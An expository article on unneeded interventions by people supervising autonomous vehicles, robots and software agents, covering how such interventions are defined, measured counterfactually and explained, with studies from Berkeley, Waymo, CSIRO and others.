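# Unneeded interventions by people who supervise autonomous systems

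## What a supervisor does and the two ways to get it wrong

An unneeded intervention occurs when a person supervising an autonomous system stops it, corrects it or takes over from it in a case the system would have handled acceptably alone. Robotics researchers also call this the supervisor's false positive. For example, a safety driver might brake for a pedestrian when the car was about to slow down anyway. An operator might take the controls of a search robot that was about to free itself, or a programmer might halt a software agent (a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself) just before it would have corrected its own mistake. Such interventions often do no harm, but each one takes up attention that a person watching several machines may have needed elsewhere.

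*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, divides the supervisor's job into monitoring and intervening. At the most demanding level of oversight, called synergy, the supervisor intervenes when outputs are wrong and leaves a well-functioning system alone, which also reduces the risks that human intervention itself introduces. By this standard, an unneeded intervention is a fault in the oversight, not just excess caution. The fault is easy to overlook because Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A needless intervention that hurts nobody doesn't affect that measure unless someone also counts what was lost by intervening.

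### The Berkeley obstacle task

A simple computer task from the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates the problem. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018), twelve people aged 18 to 29 supervised teams of simulated robotic vehicles that travelled back and forth across a screen with ten randomly placed obstacles. Each time a vehicle approached an obstacle, it had an 80% chance of detecting it and steering around it. Otherwise, it would crash unless the supervisor removed the obstacle first.

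The screen does not show which obstacles a vehicle has detected, so the supervisor has to infer this from how the vehicle moves, and the evidence comes late. The vehicles drive at a constant speed and can only steer, with a limited turn rate. With a speed of 3 and a maximum turn rate of 1 in the simulation's units, the tightest circle a vehicle can drive has a radius of 3. After a vehicle detects an obstacle, its controller keeps it on its planned course until it reaches the edge of its safe set, and only then turns it away. The safe set contains all the states (here, positions and headings) from which the vehicle can still avoid harm if it acts as well as it can. Until the turn begins, a vehicle that has detected the obstacle may follow exactly the same path as one that has not.

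So the supervisor can wait to see whether the vehicle turns, which gives more information but leaves less time to act, or remove the obstacle now, perhaps unnecessarily. Removing every obstacle doesn't solve the problem, because each removal loses the supervisor points, though fewer than a crash, and makes a new obstacle appear elsewhere. Before the main part of the experiment, each participant drove a vehicle with the keyboard for a minute, then watched scenes in which a vehicle headed for an obstacle and chose when to step in. In the main part, each participant supervised three kinds of team, which differed in how far they stayed from the obstacles they had detected.

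### The same choice, many times over

Whatever the vehicle, the supervisor decides at short intervals whether to intervene or let the system carry on, without knowing for certain what the system has perceived.

Other experiments have the same structure but give the supervisor different evidence. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) used a simulated robot arm that collects objects from grocery shelves. On each trial in which the robot sets out to collect an object unaided, the supervisor decides before the attempt whether to rely on it or to interrupt and fetch the object by joystick. The supervisor can base this decision only on the scene (above all, whether something blocks the direct path to the object) and the robot's record on earlier trials.

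*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) built a version for software agents, with AI models instead of people as the supervisors. An agent works through the back-office tasks of a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, the supervising model is given the run so far and the pending action, and outputs either "proceed" or "intervene". It may intervene only once per run, and it is not told whether the run will fail. Runs contained 17 of these decision points on average, and between 6 and 38.

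Numbers like these matter because small errors add up. Suppose a supervisor wrongly steps in at 2% of the decision points in a run that would have succeeded, and that the errors are independent. Over 17 decision points, the chance of at least one unneeded intervention is 1 − 0.98¹⁷, or about 29%. The supervisor looks excellent if errors are counted per decision but rather poor if they are counted per run, so any figure for unneeded interventions means little unless the reader knows what its author counted as a case.

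### Four outcomes and two rates

Crossing what the supervisor did with what the system would have done alone gives four outcomes.

| | The system would have failed alone | The system would have coped alone |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor steps in | Needed intervention | Unneeded intervention (false positive) |
| The supervisor lets it carry on | Miss | Justified inaction |

The layout comes from signal detection theory, the study of yes-or-no judgements on noisy evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2025) applies this theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. In the obstacle task, removing an obstacle that the approaching vehicle had not detected is a needed intervention, and failing to remove it in time is a miss. McPherson and colleagues count a false positive when the supervisor removes an obstacle that all nearby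 vehicles had detected and would have avoided.

A supervisor can avoid all false positives by never stepping in, or all misses by always stepping in. Counting only one kind of error is therefore a poor way to judge how good a supervisor is.

Two different fractions both get described as "how often the supervisor steps in needlessly". The false-positive rate is the share of cases needing no intervention in which the supervisor intervened anyway:

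false-positive rate = unneeded interventions ÷ (unneeded interventions + justified inactions)

The unneeded share is the share of all interventions that were unneeded:

unneeded share = unneeded interventions ÷ (unneeded interventions + needed interventions)

The false-positive rate and the unneeded share can differ widely. In an invented example, a supervisor watches 1,000 approaches by vehicles with the Berkeley detection rate. The vehicles fail to detect 200 obstacles, of which the supervisor removes 180, and they detect the other 800, of which the supervisor needlessly removes 160. The false-positive rate is 20% (160 of 800) and the unneeded share is 47% (160 of 340). If the vehicles improve to detect 95% of obstacles and the supervisor's habits stay the same, there are 45 needed removals and 190 unneeded ones. The false-positive rate is still 20%, but the unneeded share rises to 81%.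 The share rose because the vehicles improved, not because the supervisor's judgement got worse. Anyone inclined to blame a rising unneeded share on careless or distrustful supervision should first check whether the system has changed.

The table sorts interventions by whether they were needed, which is separate from whether they had an effect. *ReplayRCA* gives credit only for the difference an intervention makes to the outcome, but a supervising model can correctly detect that a run is failing and still choose a correction that does not save it. Field reports often record only the effect. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a 60-minute competition run in which one person supervised a fleet of exploring robots and took manual control five times. Only two of these interventions had a significant impact on the mission, but that does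 not show that the other three were unneeded. In one of the three, the supervisor tried and failed to drive a robot down a flight of stairs, and the robot may or may not have needed the help.

Timing also makes it harder to place an intervention in the table. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people four recorded runs of a robot exploring simulated tunnels and let them step in once per run. Every run included a planned failure, and the baseline was the moment when the robot had been stuck there for ten seconds. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users. Whether their early interventions were unneeded depends on what counts as the case. If it is the whole run, they were needed, because the robot was going to get stuck in the end. If it is the particular hesitation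 that prompted the novice to act, they were quite possibly unneeded, since the robot got past several such delays by itself before the one that stopped it.

### False alarms and needless requests

Two other errors go by the same names as the supervisor's false positive and belong to a different part of the arrangement.

One is a false alarm raised by the system, such as a collision warning when no collision is likely. In *Humans and Automation*, a classic paper on how people use automated equipment, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) identify false alarms as a common reason why people neglect automation. They trace many of these alarms to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers without considering how rare the danger is. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the improved vehicles, but here the warning threshold is wrong, and an engineer can reset it. A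 supervisor may respond to a false alarm with an unneeded intervention, or may see that all is well and do nothing, so any log needs separate entries for the alarm and the intervention. The term "false alarm" doesn't reliably distinguish the two, because Canale and Soulis use it for a supervisor's intervention on a run that would have succeeded, which is the supervisor's error.

The other is the needless request, in which the system stops to ask for help or approval it does not need. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) studied a surgical robot that compares the predictions of five versions of its control model and hands over to a human when the pattern of disagreement suggests a coming failure. In one set of trials on chicken tissue, the robot used only the disagreement about position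 and requested help in 10 of the 11 trials that needed it and in 3 of the 9 that did not. Those three requests were false positives by Thompson and colleagues' definition, but the human who answered them did not misjudge anything.

Robot-initiated requests appeal to designers because they make supervision easier. Thompson and colleagues point out that when the human decides when to help, someone has to watch continuously and predict correctly what the robot will do next. A robot that can ask for help makes part of that judgement itself. The shelf-picking experiment scored the two kinds of help differently, giving the team one point when the robot asked for assistance and none when the supervisor interrupted unasked. Only the unasked kind, which the supervisor initiates, is an intervention. Approving an agent's request to delete a file is not an intervention, even if the request was pointless.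 Stopping the agent from deleting a file that it was right to delete is an unneeded intervention.

When people keep handling cases the system could have managed, the fix depends on whether the system requested help or they intervened on their own. Raising the system's threshold for requesting help does nothing about a supervisor who steps in unasked.

### Attention and trust

McPherson and colleagues say false positives matter because they "needlessly drain supervisor attention and indicate a lack of trust in the system". Counting interventions in the obstacle task is not enough to establish either claim.

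False positives take some of a supervisor's attention, since noticing a vehicle and removing an obstacle both require it, but how much they take is an open question. A supervisor has to keep watching whether or not the last intervention was needed, so the demand on attention may fall by less than the number of interventions does. McPherson and colleagues used the number of interventions as a stand-in for mental strain, so testing whether fewer interventions mean less strain requires another measure of strain.

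The claim about trust is similarly circular. McPherson and colleagues propose to measure an increase in trust by a decrease in false positives, which assumes the link between the two that they need to show. They also gave participants a questionnaire with statements about trust, which is at least an independent check.

Older research on automation gives reasons to be wary of the link between trust and reliance. The standard review, *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system carry on. Trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it, because workload, awareness of the situation and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that could have done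 the job, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. Misuse is relying on automation too much. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene while a malfunctioning navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

An unneeded intervention is a single failure to rely on a system when relying on it would have been right. A long series of them amounts to disuse, but you can't tell the cause from the series alone. In the obstacle task, a participant who knows that the vehicles detect four obstacles in five, and so trusts them the right amount, will still remove some detected obstacles when the motion is ambiguous and a crash is worse than a removal. Another participant may distrust the vehicles but make few unneeded interventions because there are too many vehicles to keep up with.

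Some definitions of disuse hide this gap. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) describes disuse as the failures that result from too little trust in a robot. Under that definition, disuse always shows a lack of trust, and no experiment could find otherwise. Parasuraman and Riley define disuse by the behaviour alone, as neglect or underutilization, so studies can test what causes it.

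## Telling which interventions were unneeded

Researchers have to identify unneeded interventions before they can study what causes them. This is hard because once a supervisor brakes the car or removes the obstacle, nobody finds out what the system would have done. If the supervisor doesn't intervene, an observer can see whether the system handles the situation. Researchers can therefore use an ordinary log to tell missed interventions from justified inaction, but not to tell needed interventions from unneeded ones.

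Telling whether an intervention was unneeded is a counterfactual problem, because it depends on what would have happened without the intervention. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out that real driving shows each episode under only one action. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between what an action leads to in general and what it would have led to in a particular episode. For example, a reviewer may know that a car stops for 99 pedestrians in 100, but not whether it would have stopped for this one, because the driver braked first.

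In Pearl's three-step method, the analyst infers the state of the world in a particular episode from everything on record, changes the action, and works out what follows. Zhang and colleagues write the target as p(Yₐ′ | H, F⁺), the probability of an outcome Y under the alternative action a′, given the history H before the action and the recording F⁺ of what came after it. A prediction from the history alone, p(Y | H, a′), only estimates what generally happens when a′ follows such a history. For an intervention, a′ means leaving the system alone, and F⁺ is the recording from after the supervisor stepped in. If that recording shows the pedestrian turning away from the kerb, the car probably didn't need help, even if the scene looked alarming when the driver braked.

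### Checking what the system had detected

A simulator can remove much of the guesswork. In the Berkeley task, the program tracked which obstacles each vehicle had detected. By design, the simulated vehicles avoided every obstacle they detected, so McPherson and colleagues could use the detection data to tell whether each removal was needed.

On a real robot, detection doesn't guarantee success. If a car detects a cyclist but would have braked too late, a log of detections makes a needed intervention look unneeded. The log can also make an unneeded intervention look needed, if the car detects the cyclist half a second after the supervisor takes over and would still have had time to brake. Recording the system's plans as well would resolve some of these cases but not all, because plans change as a scene develops.

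### Running the scene forward

For real vehicles, engineers can use the recording up to the intervention to simulate the next few seconds without it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, does this when a trained operator switches off ("disengages") automated driving. Using the software version that was running at the time, the engineers simulate the car's response from the recorded sensor data and the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement. They then check whether the simulated car overlaps at any point with the recorded position of another road user. If it does, they replace that road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would have reacted, and check again for contact.

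The reaction model keeps engineers from wrongly concluding that a takeover prevented a crash. Suppose the car slows down for a pedestrian near a crossing, and the operator, seeing that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind never has to brake. If the engineers simulate the car slowing down without the takeover but keep the car behind on its recorded path, the two paths overlap, and the takeover appears to have prevented a crash. But the driver behind would probably have slowed down too. Waymo's engineers don't apply the reaction model when the paths never overlap, so they could make the opposite mistake and judge a takeover unneeded when another road user kept clear only because of what the operator did.

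Schwall and colleagues studied 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it with an operator on board. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation. Two of the 29 simulated contacts correspond to real collisions that would have been somewhat more severe without the operator.

Schwall and colleagues count every switch out of automated mode (California's rules define disengagement more narrowly), and only a tiny fraction of these switches were related to safety, so it doesn't follow that 99.9% of safety interventions were unneeded. Contact is also a narrow test of failure, since a car can block a junction without hitting anything.

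Whether a takeover counts as unneeded can depend on how analysts assume another driver would have reacted. In one case, another car came towards the Waymo vehicle in the Waymo vehicle's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because the analysts assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If they had assumed that the driver would swerve in time, the takeover would have counted as unneeded. Schwall and colleagues call their simulations "informative, but not definitive". Their models produce a single reaction to each situation, but people's reaction times vary enough to determine whether a collision happens. The models are also Waymo's own, so outsiders can't easily check them. If the models overestimate how well other drivers avoid collisions, too many takeovers will look unneeded.

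AI models can generate video of how a drive might have continued, but this footage is weak evidence about any particular intervention if the model wasn't given evidence from the recording of what happened next. Zhang and colleagues tested two such models against a driving simulator, which can rerun the same world under a different action to show the true outcome. Given only the history and the new action, the models produced footage that didn't match the rerun. In one example, a car that should have pulled out of a side street never appeared. The results improved substantially when the researchers added evidence from the recorded continuation. The tests covered only about the first second, when other road users have no time to respond to the change.

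The point where the simulation starts also matters. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020), which looks for failures that better planning could have prevented, restarts each simulation only one reaction time before the failure. An earlier restart could change the car's whole path, so the analyst would be studying a different episode. Forward simulation also works for slower robots, and Jiang and colleagues used it in their study of operator expertise.

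### Comparing missions with and without a supervisor

Another approach is to run the same task twice, once with a supervisor who may intervene and once without. Robinson, Williams and colleagues did this in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), using ground robots that searched an outdoor test site for objects such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin standing in for a survivor. Of their 16 missions, 12 compared the two conditions. The other four were hour-long cave runs whose logs they analysed afterwards.

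The 12 missions form six pairs, and both missions in a pair had the same expert operator and course layout. Every mission lasted 30 minutes, used three or four robots and had 16 objects to find. In the supervised runs, the operator could redirect the robots or drive them by remote control. In the autonomous runs, the operator could only confirm objects the robots had detected.

| Missions (supervised / autonomous) | Objects found, supervised | Objects found, autonomous | Emergency stops, supervised | Emergency stops, autonomous |
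|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 / 4 | 16 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 / 6 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 / 8 | 14 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 / 10 | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 / 12 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Robinson and colleagues report totals of 90 out of 96 objects for the supervised teams and 81 out of 96 for the autonomous ones. Their mission-by-mission lists, used in the table, give the autonomous teams only 79. The 81 apparently includes two objects in mission 8 that came too late to score. The supervised teams did better on either count, but most of their advantage comes from missions 5 and 6, where an added obstacle narrowed a passage. The operator got the supervised robots through, but the autonomous ones failed to get past it. Three of the six pairs tied. In missions 11 and 12, where both teams found everything, the autonomous team finished about four minutes sooner.

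The comparison measures what a supervisor adds to a whole mission, which a simulation of a few seconds can't do, but it doesn't show which interventions were needed. Two missions can have the same result because the operator did nothing useful, or because a rescue in one place offset a delay in another. The supervised robots spent 70% of mission time following the operator's directions, but the operator drove them by remote control for only about two minutes per run. Some of the advantage may therefore come from good planning rather than from preventing failures.

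The emergency stops are weak evidence about safety because there were only two in the supervised runs and three in the autonomous ones. The counterfactual problem also applies to them. In mission 3, a safety observer stopped a robot on a steep ramp to prevent a fall, so nobody knows whether it would have fallen.

The design limits how far the result applies to other settings. There were only two operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, and safety observers followed the robots in both conditions. The supervised run always came first, so the operator already knew the course when confirming objects in the autonomous run. This may partly explain why operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection in the supervised runs but only 1 minute 8 seconds in the autonomous ones. The other likely reason is that they had no robots to direct in the autonomous runs.

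The interviews give more direct evidence of unneeded help. After mission 1, an operator doubted that a couple of hints they had given a robot about where to go had been necessary. After mission 9, an operator thought their involvement had probably not been needed, although it had sped up some sections. The clearest harm came in a cave run outside the experiment, when operators who lacked confidence in the robots took manual control and made them roll over, damaging the hardware.

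### Asking the people who were there

Operators and outside experts can also review each intervention afterwards. They can consider context that no simulation includes, but they still have to predict what would have happened without the intervention. In Robinson and colleagues' study, one operator watched the autonomous robots choose paths that seemed to leave them too little time to cover the course. The robots covered it quickly, and the operator admitted the prediction was wrong. If the operator had been free to redirect them, the redirection would have looked needed.

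A reviewer's reliability can be measured with recordings in which nobody intervened. The reviewer watches each one up to a point before the outcome and predicts whether the system will cope. Comparing these predictions with what happened gives the reviewer's error rate. Reviewers can then judge the real interventions without seeing how they turned out, so they are less tempted to call an intervention needed because the mission went well.

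Reviewers are more useful for finding out why somebody intervened. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked drivers to record a spoken explanation after each intervention, because vehicle data alone often left the reason unclear. The reason matters because people intervene for purposes other than preventing failure.

### What counts as needing help

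People can agree on what the system would have done alone and still disagree about whether that would have been acceptable.

An intervention is easiest to identify as unneeded when the system would have succeeded with room to spare. Even then, the supervisor may have decided sensibly. In the Berkeley task, a vehicle that is about to turn can look exactly like one that is about to crash. A manager who judges the decision by what the system would have done, rather than by the evidence the supervisor had, will blame people for bad luck.

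A system may also have been about to succeed largely by luck. Suppose an engineer reruns a scene ten times, varying the other driver's reaction time slightly, and seven of the runs end in a crash. If the recorded driver happened to react quickly, a single faithful replay shows no contact and the intervention counts as unneeded. Judging by that one outcome rewards supervisors who gamble. It is better to judge the risk, either by the share of reruns that fail or by how narrowly the system avoids failure. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) grades simulated encounters by their shortest time to collision: zero is a crash, up to 0.5 seconds a near-crash, up to 1 second high risk, and up to 2 seconds risk. A reviewer could count an intervention as needed if the car would otherwise have come within half a second of a collision.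 Any such threshold is a judgement call, so the reviewer should set it before looking at the cases.

In the search missions too, whether an intervention seems unneeded can depend on whether it is judged by outcome or by risk. In mission 4, an operator watched one robot clear a whole tunnel alone, although they would normally have sent a second as a backup. The backup would have been unneeded given the outcome, but sending it would have made sense given the risk, because nobody could have done anything if the first robot had failed.

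If a system would have recovered by itself a minute later, whether the intervention was unneeded depends on how much the delay would have mattered. In mission 7, a robot had tried several times to get through a tight doorway, and the operator thought it might have managed alone, but only after a long time. A short delay is usually acceptable in a 30-minute search, though less so near the end, while a minute is far too long for a car stopped across a junction. The standard for calling an intervention unneeded therefore needs a deadline, such as the point at which the delay starts to harm the task. The deadline also limits the choice of method, because a simulation that covers a few seconds can't show whether a car would have freed itself after a minute. Where the delay is harmless, recording how much time the intervention saved is more informative than a yes-or-no judgment.

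Interventions are hardest to classify when the system is safe but behaves in a way its user dislikes, and this may be the most common case. Schwager and colleagues had 17 drivers commute for a week in a Porsche that controlled its own speed while they steered. The drivers intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 kilometres, or once every 1.7 minutes. With every driver weighted equally, 53.7% of the interventions came from personal preference. Another 27.7% dealt with situations the system wasn't built to handle, such as red lights, and 12.3% corrected wrong map or sensor data. The remaining 6% or so were accidental, unexplained or miscellaneous.

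Many of the preference interventions had nothing to do with danger. In the largest group, drivers adjusted the car's speed on straight roads, and in 85% of these cases they pushed it above the legal limit. These corrections weren't needed for safety, but they were arguably needed for user satisfaction. More than half of all the interventions in the study count as needed or unneeded depending on which of these standards the reviewer uses.

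An intervention can be needed even if a better system would have made it unnecessary. Schwager and colleagues calculate that perfect input data and individually adjusted behaviour would remove 66% of the interventions, but the input data weren't perfect. Nearly half of the corrections to the car's tracking of traffic ahead came when the car had failed to detect a vehicle, and in some of those cases the driver's help may have been essential.

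There is some evidence that preference matters even when safety is not at stake. Drivers who intervened more often per minute were less satisfied with the system (rank correlation −0.60, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). For interventions outside the system's intended scope, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. This evidence is only suggestive because there were just 17 drivers, and the same irritating behaviour by the system could cause both the interventions and the dissatisfaction.

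A takeover that the driver wants but safety doesn't require can still disrupt the traffic behind. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, studied takeovers that drivers make voluntarily "even when not critical". They recorded 34 takeovers in 48 automated scenarios in a driving simulator, 19 with a cautious driving style and 15 with an aggressive one. In the examples they present, the driver slowed sharply on taking control and fell behind where the automated car would have been. When they simulated five human-driven cars following, the disturbance spread back through them.

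Takeovers made out of impatience, as when a driver speeds up because the car is driving slowly, are best counted separately from false positives. A false positive in the signal-detection sense is a wrong judgement that the system was going to fail, and an impatient driver has made no such judgement. Counting these takeovers as false positives would make drivers seem worse at recognising danger than they are.

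### One supervisor, three rates

Once a reviewer has chosen a standard and sorted the cases, the arithmetic is simple but easy to report badly. Suppose a supervisor watches 100 encounters, in 20 of which the system needs help, and steps in 20 times, 12 of them when help was needed.

| | Needed help | Would have coped alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor stepped in | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Supervisor let it carry on | 8 | 72 | 80 |
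| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The false-positive rate is 8/80, or 10%. The unneeded share is 8/20, or 40%. The miss rate, the share of cases needing help in which the supervisor did nothing, is also 8/20, or 40%. The last two figures match only because the number of interventions happens to equal the number of cases that needed help.

Each figure gives a different impression when reported alone. A false-positive rate of 10% suggests good supervision but leaves out the eight failures that the supervisor did nothing to prevent. An unneeded share of 40% suggests meddling, and a manager might tell the supervisor to step in less, which would probably lead to more misses. A miss rate of 40% would lead the manager to ask for more interventions instead. Overall accuracy doesn't help much either, because the supervisor is right in 84 cases out of 100, while someone who never stepped in would be right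 in 80.

A second supervisor steps in 34 times on the same encounters, 18 of them rightly. Both measures of unneeded intervention are worse, with the false-positive rate rising to 20% (16 of 80) and the unneeded share to 47% (16 of 34), but the miss rate falls to 10% (2 of 20). The second supervisor helps in six more cases that need it, but also intervenes unnecessarily eight more times. Someone who saw only the false positives would prefer the first supervisor, even in a job where a failure does far more harm than an interruption.

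A count alone is even harder to interpret. McPherson and colleagues report an average of 12.54 false positives per trial for vehicles that used the standard safe set. To calculate a false-positive rate from this count, a reader would also need to know how many detected obstacles the supervisors left alone.

All these figures also depend on what the reviewer counts as needing help. Suppose the first supervisor's reviewer counts narrow escapes as cases that needed help, and finds that three of the eight unneeded interventions prevented one. The unneeded share drops from 40% to 25% (5 of 20). The reviewer must also look for narrow escapes among the 72 encounters in which the supervisor rightly did nothing under the old standard. If there are seven, they become misses, making the false-positive rate 7% (5 of 70) and the miss rate 50% (15 of 30). The supervisor's behaviour has not changed, so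 a comparison between supervisors is fair only if the reviewer applies the same standard to all of them, including in cases where nobody stepped in.

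## Finding out why supervisors step in too soon

Deciding how to reduce unneeded interventions requires knowing why supervisors make them, not just how many they make. A supervisor who underestimates how sharply a vehicle can turn may need more practice with it, but practice won't help one who can't see which obstacles the vehicle has detected.

McPherson and colleagues describe how a careful supervisor could step in too soon. Drawing on cognitive science, they suppose that the supervisor roughly simulates the robot in their head and steps in when the imagined robot is about to run out of room. If the imagined robot is clumsier than the real one, the supervisor acts while the real one is still safe.

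### The idealised supervisor

The model begins with the robot's true dynamics, f(x, u, d), which describe how the state x (for the Berkeley vehicles, position and heading) changes under a steering command u and an outside disturbance d. The obstacle region K contains every state the robot must avoid, such as those where it touches an obstacle.

Each state also gets a score l(x) that is negative inside K and positive outside it, such as the signed distance to the obstacle's edge. The value function V(x) is the lowest score the robot will reach from state x if it steers as well as possible while the disturbance is as bad as possible. With distance as the score, a value of 0.5 means that the robot can stay at least half a unit from the obstacle, and a negative value means that no steering can guarantee it will avoid a crash. The true safe set therefore consists of the states where V(x) is zero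 or more.

The supervisor has a private version of all this. They believe in dynamics f_S, which may differ from f, and so judge states by a different value function, V_S(x). They may also want some room to spare, so they step in when V_S(x) falls to a margin μ instead of waiting for zero. The supervisor's safe set therefore contains the states where V_S(x) is at least μ. If a vehicle has detected the obstacle, an intervention is a false positive whenever

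V_S(x) ≤ μ while V(x) > 0.

The first condition means that the supervisor thinks the vehicle is in danger, and the second that it can still save itself.

McPherson and colleagues also assume that the supervisor is conservative, meaning that V_S(x) is at or below μ wherever V(x) is at or below zero. Such an idealised supervisor never lets a robot leave the true safe set, so the model doesn't cover someone who overrates the robot's agility and steps in too late. In the experiment, they excluded any participant whose interventions implied a safe set that broke this assumption, and their results cover 11 of the 12 participants.

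Finally, the model includes noise. Each time the supervisor judges the situation, they make a random error w, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero, and step in if V_S(x) + w ≤ μ. The noise represents misperception and variation in reaction time. Because every judgement brings a new error, checking more often creates more chances to err. If a vehicle's value is two standard deviations above the margin, the supervisor has a 2.3% chance of intervening after a single look, but about a 21% chance of intervening at least once in ten independent looks. Real errors are probably less independent, since someone who misjudges a distance at one glance is likely to misjudge it at the next. Still, a supervisor who checks often could make more unneeded interventions than one who checks rarely, even if both have the same beliefs about the robot.

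### A turning circle that is too wide

The Berkeley vehicles have a speed of 3 and a true turn rate of 1, so their turning radius is 3. A supervisor who believes the turn rate is only 0.75 would expect a radius of 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4. This belief is realistic, because a turn rate of 0.75 best fitted a set of real interventions that McPherson and colleagues present as an example.

Now let a vehicle drive straight at the centre of a round obstacle of radius r and turn as hard as it can when it is a distance d from that centre. It follows a circle of radius R, whose own centre lies a distance R to the vehicle's side. By Pythagoras's theorem, the centres of the turning circle and the obstacle are √(d² + R²) apart. The vehicle just grazes the obstacle when this equals R + r, so the last safe distance is

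d = √((R + r)² − R²) = √(r² + 2Rr).

For an obstacle of radius 1, this gives a distance of √7, or about 2.65, with the true turning radius and √9, or 3, with the imagined one. A vehicle that has detected the obstacle drives straight until its distance is 2.65, then turns away. The supervisor expects it to turn by 3, sees that it hasn't, and removes the obstacle. The supervisor will expect a collision whenever a vehicle is still driving straight between 3 and 2.65, although it can still turn in time.

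A supervisor who underestimates the vehicle's turn rate by a quarter steps in only about 0.12 units of time too early. A safety margin can matter more. On a head-on approach, the value is √(d² + R²) − R − r, so a supervisor who believes the turning radius R is 4 and wants an extra half unit of clearance steps in at a distance d of 3.77. The false belief adds 0.35 to that distance, and the margin adds another 0.77. Training that corrected only the belief about the turning radius would leave most of the problem in place.

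A wrong belief about the radius and a deliberate safety margin can also produce the same behaviour. A supervisor who knows the true radius but wants 0.24 units of clearance will still step in at a distance of 3. Head-on approaches alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Cars that close in faster than a driver would

Drivers on real roads also seem to compare the car's behaviour with an internal standard. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from driving systems they were supervising. They studied "looming", which is how fast the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing, divided by the size of the gap. If a car is 50 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, the looming is 0.1 per second.

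Wang and Zhou first fitted a braking formula to 822 episodes recorded just after a takeover, when a person was driving. For the assisted driving before takeovers, they then calculated how much looming there would have been if the car had braked according to the formula, starting from its actual state one second earlier. They called any actual looming above that amount excess looming.

The main analysis covered 1,887 episodes in which an assisted car was closing on the vehicle ahead, 308 of which ended in disengagement. Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming was associated with roughly 20% higher odds of disengagement in the next quarter-second, after adjusting for speed, current looming and other factors.

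This fits the idea that drivers step in when the car doesn't behave as they expect, but the support is modest. Adding excess looming raised the model's score for predicting which moments would end in disengagement from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The formula describes how drivers brake on average, and Wang and Zhou caution that it doesn't measure what any particular driver expects. They also didn't test whether the takeovers were needed.

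The Berkeley model also differs in that its supervisor is wrong about what the vehicle can do. A driver may know that the car can brake harder and later than a person would, and still take over because the approach is unpleasant. Excess looming would be high in both cases.

### Novices and experts

If false beliefs about a robot cause early interventions, people who know the robot well should step in later. Jiang and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO and Monash University, found this pattern in their tunnel study. They sorted participants by self-reported experience into 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experienced users, and the novices stepped in earliest.

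Participants' explanations suggest that the novices were using a different rule, not just a less accurate simulation. They looked for obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. More experienced participants gave the robot time to recover. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes got free in that time. The timing data fit this reading. Under the Berkeley model, inexperience should make judgements noisier, but timing varied less among the novices than in the other groups, as it would if the novices were all reacting to the same visible cue.

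Intervening early did little for the mission. Jiang and colleagues ran the simulation forward from each intervention and measured how much of the tunnels the robot explored. Novices' interventions didn't significantly change coverage compared with leaving the robot alone (p = 0.13), while those of experienced and intermediate participants increased it. One likely reason is that novices often pointed the robot in an unhelpful direction. In the first scenario, they and the intermediates sent it into a narrow tunnel. The limit of one intervention per run may have contributed too, because someone who intervened at an early hesitation couldn't do so again when the robot got properly stuck.

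In one of the four scenarios, the robot did better alone than with human help. It met no serious difficulty until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The others had apparently already used their intervention on something less important, when the robot didn't need help.

Self-doubt doesn't seem to explain why the novices acted early. On a ten-point scale, they rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, compared with 6.8 for the experienced users and only 4.2 for the intermediates. Only 19 of the 27 people answered this question, but if the pattern is real, a supervisor's confidence is a poor indicator of whether they are stepping in too soon.

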